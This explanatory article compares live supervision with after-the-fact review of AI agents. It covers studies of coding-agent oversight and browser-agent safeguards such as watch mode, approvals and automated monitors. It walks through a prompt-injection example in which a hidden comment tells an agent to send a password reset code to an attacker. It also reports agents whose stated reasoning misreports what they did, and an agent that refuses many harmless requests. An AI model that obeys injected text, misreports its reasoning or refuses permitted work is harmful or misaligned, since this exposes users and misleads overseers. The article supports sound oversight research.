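# Watching AI agents live or reviewing their work afterwards

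## What are live supervision and after-the-fact review?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a shell (a program in which people type commands to a computer). Some agents, called computer-use agents, operate ordinary software through the screen, clicking and typing as a person would. People give agents work such as repairing a program or keeping the books. Agents get some of this work wrong, so the people who delegate it need a way to check it.

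Under live supervision, a person follows the agent's actions as they happen and can pause, correct or stop it. Under after-the-fact review, the person lets the agent finish and then examines the output, the trace, or both. The trace is the stored record of the agent's actions, tool results and written reasoning. Researchers use the nearly equivalent terms synchronous and asynchronous oversight. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, tutors oversaw an AI system asynchronously by reading its stored chats with students and giving feedback on its answers.

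Live supervision and after-the-fact review are both forms of human oversight, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. By this definition, someone must be responsible for oversight, and it succeeds if harms become rarer or milder. The framework is for high-risk uses, where an organisation can appoint an overseer. For example, a hospital can have a senior radiologist audit its diagnostic software's output. With an everyday agent, the person who wants the work done is usually the overseer too, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this double role among the reasons why overseeing agents is hard.

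### Three errors in the supplier accounts

Imagine a small firm whose owner asks an agent to bring the supplier accounts up to date. The agent works for two hours and takes 300 actions, one every 24 seconds on average. It reads invoices, fills in a spreadsheet, writes to suppliers and pays bills, and 297 of those actions are fine. The other three are errors:

- The agent enters an invoice under the wrong category in the spreadsheet. Anyone can correct that at any time.
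- It emails a price list to the wrong supplier. Nobody can take that back once it has left.
- It pays the wrong account. The bank can recall the payment for 30 minutes, and no longer.

The three mistakes look much alike on the screen. Each is an ordinary action with one wrong value (a category, an address, an account number), but they differ in how long a person has to correct them. Users seem to feel this difference too. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied students working with a general-purpose agent. The task that the researchers had framed as highest in stakes scored like the low-stakes ones. A different task, whose action was irreversible and visible to outsiders, made students trust the agent less and want it to ask first. The two tasks differed in several ways, so the study cannot show which property caused this reaction, but high stakes alone did not produce it.

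The question is which of these errors each kind of oversight catches, and how much attention each takes. Watching the whole run takes the owner the same two hours that the agent needs, and she could have used that time to do part of the accounts herself. Reviewing the results afterwards could be much quicker, but by then the price list has been in the wrong inbox for an hour.

### From the first limits to the last audit

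Oversight can begin before the agent does anything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers and found two kinds of work at this stage. One was setting limits: what the agent may never delete, which code libraries it must not use, how much it may do without asking. The other was co-planning, in which developer and agent draft a plan together and cut the task into pieces small enough to test. (The researchers asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the tidy sequence partly reflects their questions, as they acknowledge.)

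Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, emphasise this early stage. They start from the human-factors researcher Thomas Sheridan's older account of people supervising automated machinery, in which the supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors, intervenes and learns for next time. They argue that agents leave less room for monitoring and intervening. A person who steps in on every action gains little by delegating, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she discovers accumulating harm too late. They conclude that she has to exercise more of her control by setting rules beforehand, including rules about when the agent must come back to her, and by revising those rules after each run. They present this as an addition to watching and reviewing, because rules alone would not be enough. For example, our firm's owner could allow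 payments only to accounts on an approved list, which would stop a payment to a stranger but not a payment to the wrong supplier on the list.

Approving a plan has a similar gap. The plan for the supplier accounts might include "send the new price list to the supplier", which is what the owner wants, but the wrong address appears only when the agent fills it in. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in the details of an action.

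With step approval, the agent stops before it acts and proceeds only if the person agrees. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends this where the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's ordinary scope. For the supplier accounts, that would cover emails and payments but not work on the spreadsheet. The agent need not stop everything while it waits for an answer. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that the software work out which later actions depend on the one awaiting approval and suspend only those.

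During the run, the person may watch from start to finish, look in occasionally, or not watch at all. She can also arrange checkpoints, where the agent stops at a planned point so that someone can check the work so far. At a checkpoint after the first fifty invoices, the reviewer checks fifty completed entries, whereas step approval covers a single action before the agent takes it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds unscheduled reviews, which the coordinating software can trigger when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. The software pauses the relevant action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Between these stops, the agent is in unattended execution when nobody is watching and no request for approval is due. An automated monitor may still be running. This software, often another AI model, examines the agent's actions and can flag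 or block them, or call a person in.

After the run, people review the finished work, and they may audit a sample weeks later. The firm's accountant might check twenty entries a month and find that the agent keeps filing freight under packaging. She can correct those entries, but changing the instructions before next month helps more. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight systemic, meaning that people look at behaviour across many tasks, over days or weeks, and change the system or how the organisation uses it.

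### Seeing an action first, or seeing it happen

An approver sees an action before it happens, and a watcher sees it as it happens. People easily lump the two together as keeping a "human in the loop" because both take place during the run. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approver to a gate, which lets nothing through until somebody opens it, and the watcher to a switch, which lets somebody redirect a process that otherwise continues by itself. A well-known scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens puts the two on adjacent levels: at level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless she vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux object that the scale makes this look like one more small increment, when the person's causal role has changed in kind.

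If an approver steps away, the agent waits, but if a watcher steps away, the agent carries on and the payment goes through. An approver can still fail by clicking yes without reading. Baum and Laux deny that someone who does this is overseeing anything, even though the system cannot act without their click.

How much a watcher can do about the email depends on how the agent sends it. A computer-use agent opens a message window, types an address, attaches the file and clicks the send button, so an alert watcher has some seconds to spot the wrong name on the screen. An agent with a direct connection to the mail account may do all of that in one command, and by the time the command appears in the log, the supplier has the price list. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes consulting the user only after taking an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

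People watching an agent also differ in what they can do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user, and the last two roles are approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity logs and shut the agent off in an emergency, but cannot give it any input. A live supervisor can do much more than an observer, such as telling the agent to use a different supplier and letting the work continue.

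Live supervision and after-the-fact review overlap more than their names suggest. Suppose the agent only queues the payments, and the owner releases them when it has finished. She is checking completed work, but no money has moved yet. Baum and Laux would class this arrangement as synchronous, with a delay, because their test is whether a person can step in before the output takes effect, however long that takes. Holding back the output therefore gives a reviewer an approver's powers. In their scheme, review after the output takes effect can only change what the system does next. This is right for a decision that has already done its damage, but much of an agent's work can still be corrected. For example, a wrong category in the spreadsheet is just as easy to fix a few days later.

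### Noticing, understanding, deciding, intervening

An overseer has to notice that something may be wrong, understand what it is and how much it matters, decide what to do, and do it. These four steps follow the loop that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which overseers then go back to monitoring to see what changed. A person can fail at any step, and different ways of overseeing help with different steps.

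| Task | Step approval | Live supervision | After-the-fact review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | One proposed action at a time | Every action, at the agent's pace | Output and trace, at the reviewer's pace |
| Understand | The action, often with little of what led to it | The action in context, until the next one arrives | The whole run and how it turned out |
| Decide | Yes or no, while the agent waits | Stop it or let it run, often within seconds | Keep, repair or redo, with time to ask someone |
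| Intervene | Refuse before anything has happened | Pause, correct or stop; earlier actions may already be final | Undo what is still open to undoing; change the rules for next time |

To notice a problem, a person must have access to the relevant cue and pick it out. A live supervisor has many cues. Mitchell and colleagues list the agent's running reasoning, the tools it selects, the values it passes to them, its plans, its exchanges with other software and the content it produces, all of which arrive faster than most people can follow. A reviewer who looks only at the output has far fewer cues. Mitchell and colleagues argue that output review alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, so somebody has to assess the actions in real time. Their claim about output review is persuasive. A miscategorised invoice is a silent defect, an error that no failed test, crash or warning reveals, and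 it looks as plausible as the other entries in the finished spreadsheet. The need for real-time assessment follows less directly, because a reviewer can open the trace afterwards and compare the entry with the invoice. However, traces can also be unreliable, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which an agent's stated reasoning did not match what drove its actions.

An agent's work is often harder to understand in the middle of a job than at the end. A watcher who sees the agent enter a strange category in the spreadsheet can't be sure whether it has made a mistake or is putting the invoice there temporarily until it has read the next one. A reviewer can find out which it was, but may have to search through 300 lines of log. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) therefore suggests that interfaces group actions by goal and sub-goal instead of listing them chronologically. The same grouping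 would help a watcher, who could then intervene with instructions about the task ("don't contact suppliers today") rather than about single clicks.

For the remaining two tasks, timing matters most. A reviewer can take a day to decide, which helps with the spreadsheet but is too long for the payment. She can still recall the payment only if the agent made it near the end of the run and she looks promptly. She can't recall the email, whatever she decides.

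### What an overseer needs

Whether a person in any of these positions can do the job is a further matter, and the most widely used answer comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power.** She has the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, here the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, and so does someone with a broken stop button.
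- **Epistemic access.** She has sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she must decide, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on any course of action open to her and, having decided, follow through with it.
- **Fitting intentions.** What she intends fits the role: she wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests at stake.

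On their account, the first three also make a person morally responsible, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. Someone who cannot stop an error is therefore not morally responsible for failing to stop it, whatever her job title.

In the supplier accounts example, each kind of oversight may fall short on a different condition. The owner who reads the trace that evening may have excellent epistemic access to the misdirected email but no causal power over it. Had she watched live, she could have stopped the agent at any moment, but her self-control would have been in doubt. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Watching two hours of correct invoices is almost as uneventful, and experiments on long watches also find that attention drifts. If the agent must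 wait for her approval, she has causal power, but her intentions may conflict because she also wants the accounts finished. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfair selection by the software.

They reach these conditions by argument, not experiment, and deliberately leave words like "sufficient" vague. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants it may be enough that someone can overrule the ranking. Effectiveness is also a matter of degree, and they don't say how much a given job requires. The spreadsheet's owner has enough causal power if she has an hour free next week.

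## Do people watch their agents or check afterwards?

Programmers took up agents earlier than other professions, so most of the evidence on how people oversee them concerns coding. The broadest study is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the model Claude and Claude Code, a coding agent built on it. Its researchers analysed millions of interactions, some from Claude Code and some from customers' own software that uses Claude. For privacy reasons they could not read the sessions, so they had Claude classify details such as why a user interrupted or how complex the task was.

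Anthropic measured Claude Code's work in turns. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, and then fell somewhat. Anthropic suspects the fall came because the user base doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

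In a 45-second turn, the user hardly has to choose between watching and reviewing. They wait, read the result and type the next request. The choice does arise in the two-hour run on the supplier accounts, but fewer than one turn in a thousand came close to that length.

### More automatic approval, more interruptions

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default, and users could switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

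This is consistent because the approval setting changes how a user can stop the agent. If the owner of our firm must approve each action, she can refuse when the agent proposes to email the price list to the wrong supplier, so she has little reason to interrupt. With automatic approval, the request never appears, and interrupting is the only way to stop the agent mid-run. She would therefore interrupt more often even if she paid no more attention than before.

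Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That may be right, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may instead take on harder tasks, which need more input. The two comparisons also cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. The researchers also plotted approvals and interruptions separately, so the two curves don't show whether the same people approve automatically and interrupt.

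Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This doesn't refute the finding that experienced users interrupt more often per turn, because interventions per session are a different measure. But it is a reason not to assume that people end up interrupting often as they gain experience.

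### Attention leaves few marks in a log

An interruption is evidence that someone was present. A log without one looks the same whether the user read every line or was away.

People who interrupt an agent are not always following its work. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, so they had presumably read some of the work. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a user can notice that an agent is slow without reading its work. For agents that operate websites, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) measures interventions in more detail, including how many steps the person takes compared with the agent, when in the task they step in, and whether the agent gets control back afterwards. These measures would distinguish a quick correction from a takeover, but not a user who watches without stepping in from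 one who is absent.

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (2026) examined this more directly, classifying what users did while a design agent worked. In 29.8% of 255 turns, users left the agent alone from the start, and in 14.1% they only observed. The other turns mixed these patterns or included others, such as completing one of the agent's pending subtasks. However, the researchers built the system so that people could join in without disrupting the agent, which gave users more reason to stay than most coding agents do.

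The logs also leave out many of the runs that nobody is likely to watch. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, excludes non-interactive use and calls it a substantial share of activity. The February figures on approval and interruption also come only from interactive sessions.

### Most corrections come when the agent has stopped

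*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. They pushed back against finished output about ten times as often, in 45.7% of turns, by correcting it, rejecting it or reporting a failure. The developers were early adopters and a language model did most of the labelling, but neither fact easily explains such a large gap.

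These people reviewed the work afterwards, in small portions. In Anthropic's larger sample, a typical session had about four turns, and each request set off about ten actions. At that rate, the 300 actions on the supplier accounts would have come in about 30 portions, and the owner could have checked the work after each. Developers also use these pauses to work out what they want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which summarises Tang and colleagues' analysis of 11,579 sessions, reports that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and refine their requests as they go.

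Sometimes the agent itself stops. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%.

The portions grow with the user's skill. A request from a novice set off about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. Human involvement also thins out as the work gets harder. In the software that Anthropic's customers had built, a person was involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. (Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.)

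A stop doesn't guarantee that the user checks the work carefully, either. In 41% of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer finally saved to the project. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where the person and the agent both wrote code. The researchers note that the agent may have done better work in the sessions where it wrote nearly all the code, or users may have checked it less.

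### Why developers seldom watched

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used agents daily. The developers described setting limits and co-planning, then monitoring the agent in real time and reviewing the finished work. They talked most about review. They rarely monitored, and most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked, though they skimmed when they did look.

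The researchers suggest that a quick glance or a look at the result seemed enough mainly because co-planning left the agent only small pieces of work, so each run was short and mostly simple. Two other problems made watching less useful. One developer found that the agent's explanations of its own actions were wrong about 10% of the time and sounded just as confident when they were wrong. Spotting a problem early also did not always help, because an agent that had gone wrong often failed to recover when told so. One developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

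This finding is compatible with experienced Claude Code users interrupting in 9% of turns, because people can intervene fairly often without watching closely. The interviewed developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took abnormally long, and slowness was also among the most common reasons for interrupting Claude Code.

How thoroughly the developers reviewed code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Reviewing was slow, partly because the developers had not written the code. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. The developers also felt they had to reread everything each time the agent fixed an error, in case it had changed something else.

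To save time, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the plan as a record of what the agent had done. If the plan was good, they assumed that the agent had followed it and that the result was good too.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's explanations and its summaries of changes for anything that looked out of place.
- In unfamiliar territory, they trusted the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language that they had not known a month earlier, after finding that every line "looked legit".

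Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an overwhelming amount of material, not as laziness. Some are riskier than others. Good tests are real evidence, and one developer was willing to ignore the code entirely if people took full responsibility for the tests. A plan is weaker evidence because it leaves details open, such as the address on an email. Trusting agents in unfamiliar areas seems the most dangerous, because reviewers check less carefully where they are least able to notice a mistake. One participant gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, but agreement helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes.

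Twelve of the 17 worked at the same technology company as the researchers, and all of them gave their agents fairly small tasks. If they could skip watching because the tasks were small, their habits are a poor guide to runs that last for hours.

### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a laboratory

Scientists have a reason to look beyond an agent's output, because a result counts only if the method behind it is sound. *The Oversight Fallacy* by Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The team was testing agents on routine laboratory tasks. It ran them under fixed conditions and then examined their outputs, traces and failures, rather than watching them continuously.

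One task used videos of fruit flies under a light that went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its final numbers fell within the permitted tolerance, and the team at first considered the run a success. When they audited the agent's method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so checking only the output would not have revealed the error.

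The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, monitored the agent by looking for a few telling signs. In another task, the agent had to classify whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so Ryo plotted the positions of both and looked for two curves moving in opposite phase. If they did not, something had gone wrong before the agent assigned any labels. This check takes seconds and is closer to a checkpoint than to watching the agent work. But it can miss errors. The laboratory used one programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The curves still alternate and the program still runs without errors.

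Steering, the third practice, meant deciding how much of the method to specify beforehand. The team compared sparse instructions with detailed ones that listed intermediate steps and supplied helper code. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse version, but the detailed version cost more to run, which Ryo had not expected. Detailed instructions also took away part of what the team wanted to test, and the project's supervisor worried that they could give away the solution and leave the agent only to assemble it.

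The evidence is narrow. The field notes that Passi and Singh cite date from October to December 2025 and concern one team, whose job was to evaluate agents. Scientists who just want their data analysed may well audit less. Passi also co-wrote the interview study with the developers, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Still, the fly case is a concrete example of how reading traces can reveal what someone reading only the outputs would miss.

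### Fewer approvals by late 2026

Newer data suggest that people have kept reviewing results while paying less attention to individual actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. An action such as running a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the code.

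Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This may be because the heaviest users hear of more incidents and also grow more used to approving actions, but a survey taken at a single point in time cannot show whether that is the reason. The sample was not representative, and the developers reported their own habits. Most said that agents had lightened their workload, though many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

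Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in actual use, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. About 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again before running shell commands. When users still had to answer requests, they approved 97% of those for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. They evidently scrutinized what the agent was going to do much more than how it would do it. Similarly, in Anthropic's sample of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

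Anthropic published the newer figures to justify a change to its product, so it had an interest in showing that users had come to approve actions out of habit. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started with an automated monitor that checks each action and blocks those it classes as risky. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Newer users who start with this setting may never go through a period of approving each action, so they may not repeat the gradual shift that Anthropic measured over the previous winter.

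## How do consumer agents make the user watch or take over?

The developers in those studies mostly chose how closely to watch. Some consumer agents, which shop, book tables and sort email in a web browser, leave the user less choice. They stop working on certain sites if the user goes away. At certain steps, they ask the user to take over or give approval, or they refuse to continue.

OpenAI built all four mechanisms into Operator, a browser agent released to a limited group of users in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes the errors that OpenAI wanted to prevent. Without safeguards, the agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance across 100 requests of the kind OpenAI expected from users. Eight took only minutes to reverse. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, a medication reminder with the wrong date, a wrong food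 order and two bulk removals of email labels.

An attacker can also make an agent go wrong through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or an email so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* gives the example of an agent that is looking for a restaurant and comes across a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's mailbox and send it to the attacker's website.

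### Watch mode

OpenAI's Operator had a "watch mode" that required users to supervise it live on sensitive sites, such as email and financial services. If the user became inactive or left the page, the agent paused, and the user could resume the task on returning.

OpenAI changed the rule slightly with each product. ChatGPT agent took over Operator's functions in July 2025. Once it was logged into an email or bank account in its visual browser, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). The agent paused if the user became inactive or left the conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with the agent built in. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent would pause on certain sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. In Atlas, the user had to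 keep the agent's tab active.

These details determine how much of the restaurant attack the user would be present for. Under the July rule, she would have to stay from the moment the agent entered her mailbox, so she would still be there when it opened the attacker's site. In Atlas, OpenAI required the user to watch the tab with the sensitive information, so the requirement may no longer apply once the agent has copied the code and moved on. The July rule applied only to the visual browser, so an agent that read the same messages through a direct connection would not have triggered it. The user would have had little to look at in that case anyway.

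OpenAI described the sensitive sites by example, so users could not easily tell when watch mode would apply. Simon Willison, a British programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, tried Atlas on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on a banking site the day after the launch. He reports in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that neither site seemed to trigger watch mode, and that the agent kept navigating after he had switched to another application. This was one informal test, and switching applications may leave the browser tab active, so Atlas could have followed its rule even though nobody was looking at the tab.

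### Taking over to type a password

Takeover protects passwords and payment details. When Operator needed either, it asked the user to take control of the browser, and OpenAI promised not to collect or screenshot what the user typed. Browser agents work from screenshots, so without this arrangement the password could end up in the stored conversation. ChatGPT agent used the same arrangement. When the user handed back control, it tried to continue from where it had stopped, though it sometimes had to ask again.

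A takeover requires the user to be at the screen only briefly, and often before the agent has done anything that could go wrong. It hides the password from the agent but still gives the agent access to the account. Once the owner of our firm has signed in to her email, the agent can write to suppliers from her address. The browser also stores the login, so she may not have to be there for next week's run.

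### Confirmation and refusal

OpenAI trained its agents to stop and ask the user before an action that changes something in the outside world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. This is step approval limited to consequential actions. OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, and it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. An updated version scored 94% in May 2025. ChatGPT agent scored 91%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate because of flaws in the test. It scored 100% on financial transactions and 99.9% on "high-stakes communications". In the supplier accounts, the agent would almost certainly ask before paying the wrong account, but it is less clear whether it would treat a price list as a high-stakes communication.

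OpenAI estimates that asking users for confirmation cuts the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. The agent asked for confirmation in a similar share of cases, so the estimate seems to depend on users noticing the error whenever they are asked. That looks optimistic, since Claude Code's users approve nearly all such requests.

Refusing a task requires no attention from the user. Operator declined high-stakes tasks such as bank transfers and share purchases, and it refused 94% of such requests in a test set. It also turned down a good deal of harmless work. On OpenAI's standard test for excessive caution, it answered 55% of the harmless requests, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI developed it from. ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 98% for the last version of Operator, so about one in nine still reached the other safeguards.

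### What replaced watch mode

By late 2026, OpenAI had replaced these three products with ChatGPT Work. The company withdrew ChatGPT agent and announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI says ChatGPT Work can continue a project for hours, whereas automated tasks in Atlas tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026).

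ChatGPT Work has a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer. In July 2026 OpenAI told users to use it only on public sites that required no sign-in or payment, so it could not do damage in private accounts. Notebookcheck reports that on 25 August OpenAI began letting it sign in to websites. The user types the password into a secure form, which passes it to the remote browser without showing it to the model. Before the user enters the password, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing.

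OpenAI did not start requiring users to watch again when the agent gained access to private accounts. *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page in force in late 2026, does not mention watch mode. According to the page, a task can continue after users close the computer or turn off the phone, and it pauses when the agent needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. By default, the agent also asks before visiting a new website. Users can let ChatGPT approve sites that look safe, or allow all sites, which OpenAI advises against. Under either setting, the agent still asks for confirmation before bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. Users can still take over when the agent gets stuck.

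OpenAI doesn't explain the change on that page, but a plausible reason is the length of the runs, since having to watch for hours is a much greater burden than having to watch for a few minutes. One use OpenAI suggests for the cloud browser is reconciling invoices and updating accounting software, which is almost exactly our firm's task. The owner can now leave the agent working and come back when it reaches the payments.

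Other OpenAI documentation only advises the user to be present. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also operate ordinary applications on the user's computer, and OpenAI's *Computer Use* recommends staying present while it handles payment, security or password settings. In the ChatGPT desktop app, the user and agent can both see the same web page, so the user can follow the work, but OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* doesn't mention the agent pausing if the user looks away.

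### Claude in Chrome and other designs

Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, never asks the user to prove that she is present. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, she picks one of three modes. In manual mode, the agent asks for approval before each action. In an older version of the side panel, it instead asks her to approve a plan and then sensitive steps. In automatic mode, the default in the newer panel, a safety check of each action replaces most of these requests. The third mode skips both the approvals and the safety check, but the guide lists a few actions that need permission in every mode, such as entering potentially sensitive information into a website.

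Anthropic relies more on refusal than OpenAI does. Claude in Chrome is not allowed to make purchases or other financial transactions, create accounts, or permanently delete emails and files, even with the user's permission. If those refusals hold, it cannot pay the wrong supplier. It could still email the price list to the wrong person, because sending an email does not always need permission, and the automatic check, which looks for dangers such as stolen data and prompt injection, may miss a mistaken address. Anthropic advises users to supervise closely, or return to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

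The French company Mistral AI uses a different rule. Its office agent, Work, asks for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service, according to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*. If the firm kept its spreadsheet in such a service, Work would ask for approval before entering each category, including the wrong one.

| Product | What triggers the user's duty | What the user must do | If the user is away or not paying attention |
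|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | Sensitive sites, such as email | Stay active on the page | Pauses if she leaves or is inactive; continues if she is active but not looking |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | A logged-in email or bank account in the visual browser | Stay active in the conversation for the rest of the run | As with Operator |
| Atlas (October 2025) | Sensitive sites, such as banks | Keep the agent's tab active | Pauses if she changes tab; continues if the tab is active but she is not looking |
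| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser (late 2026) | New sites, sign-ins, consequential actions | Answer the request or sign in | Waits at each request; otherwise continues |
| Claude in Chrome, manual | Each action, in the newer panel | Allow or deny | Waits |
| Claude in Chrome, automatic | Protected actions, and some that the safety check stops | Answer when asked | Waits at each request; continues with whatever passes the check |
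| Claude in Chrome, approvals skipped | A few protected actions | Give permission for those | Continues with everything else, unchecked |
| Mistral's Work | Any change in a connected service | Approve or refuse | Waits |

### An active tab and an absent mind

In watch mode, the agent pauses when the user stops watching, just as it would if it needed approval from a user who was away. If the user leaves while the agent is working in her mailbox, the agent stops and sends no email until she returns. This helps even if the agent doesn't detect that it is making a mistake.

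But the software can only detect signs of presence. OpenAI's system cards don't define inactivity. If the software measures mouse and keyboard use, it could treat a user who sits still and reads every line as absent, and miss that another is scrolling while talking on the phone. An active tab is weaker evidence, since it stays active when the user leaves the desk. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares watching an agent on a banking site to keeping one's hands on the wheel of a self-driving car, but a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road. It would take experiments to find out whether a user who does look at the screen would spot the wrong address.

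Scheduled tasks can conflict with watch mode. Users of ChatGPT agent could set a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly, so that nobody had to be there when it ran. But if the owner schedules her invoice run for six in the morning and it opens her mailbox in the visual browser, watch mode should pause it until she arrives, so scheduling it helps her little. The help page describes both features but doesn't explain how they work together.

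A design based on confirmations suits scheduled work better. The agent works through the invoices and waits for her at the first payment. Nobody watched the entries it made before breakfast, which is acceptable if it chose a wrong category but less so if it sent an email it did not recognise as consequential.

Long, dull tasks create a similar tension even when the user is at her desk. In February 2026 OpenAI made the agent in Atlas more persistent on repetitive work, such as going through hundreds of emails, according to the *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. OpenAI had originally used email to illustrate why watch mode was necessary. As the agent got better at such work, a conscientious user would have had to spend more hours watching it.

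### Is the user the main defence?

When Atlas came out, Willison complained in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI had not explained how it would stop prompt injections. As far as he could see, the main defence was to expect the user to watch the agent carefully at all times. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied the next day by describing several defences, including watch mode. He said OpenAI had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, hired people to attack it, and built systems to detect and quickly block attacks. Users could also run the agent logged out of their accounts, so that a hijacked agent would have little to steal.

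OpenAI's earlier documents support Stuckey on the design. A May 2025 supplement on Operator calls an automated monitor "the primary layer of defense" (OpenAI, 2025). The monitor reads the agent's screen and pauses the agent when something looks suspicious. It missed one borderline case among 77 attempted injections and raised false alarms on only 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. A person could not be expected to match that over thousands of screens. Without the monitor, 23% of 31 test injections still succeeded against Operator's first model, down from 62% before OpenAI's countermeasures.

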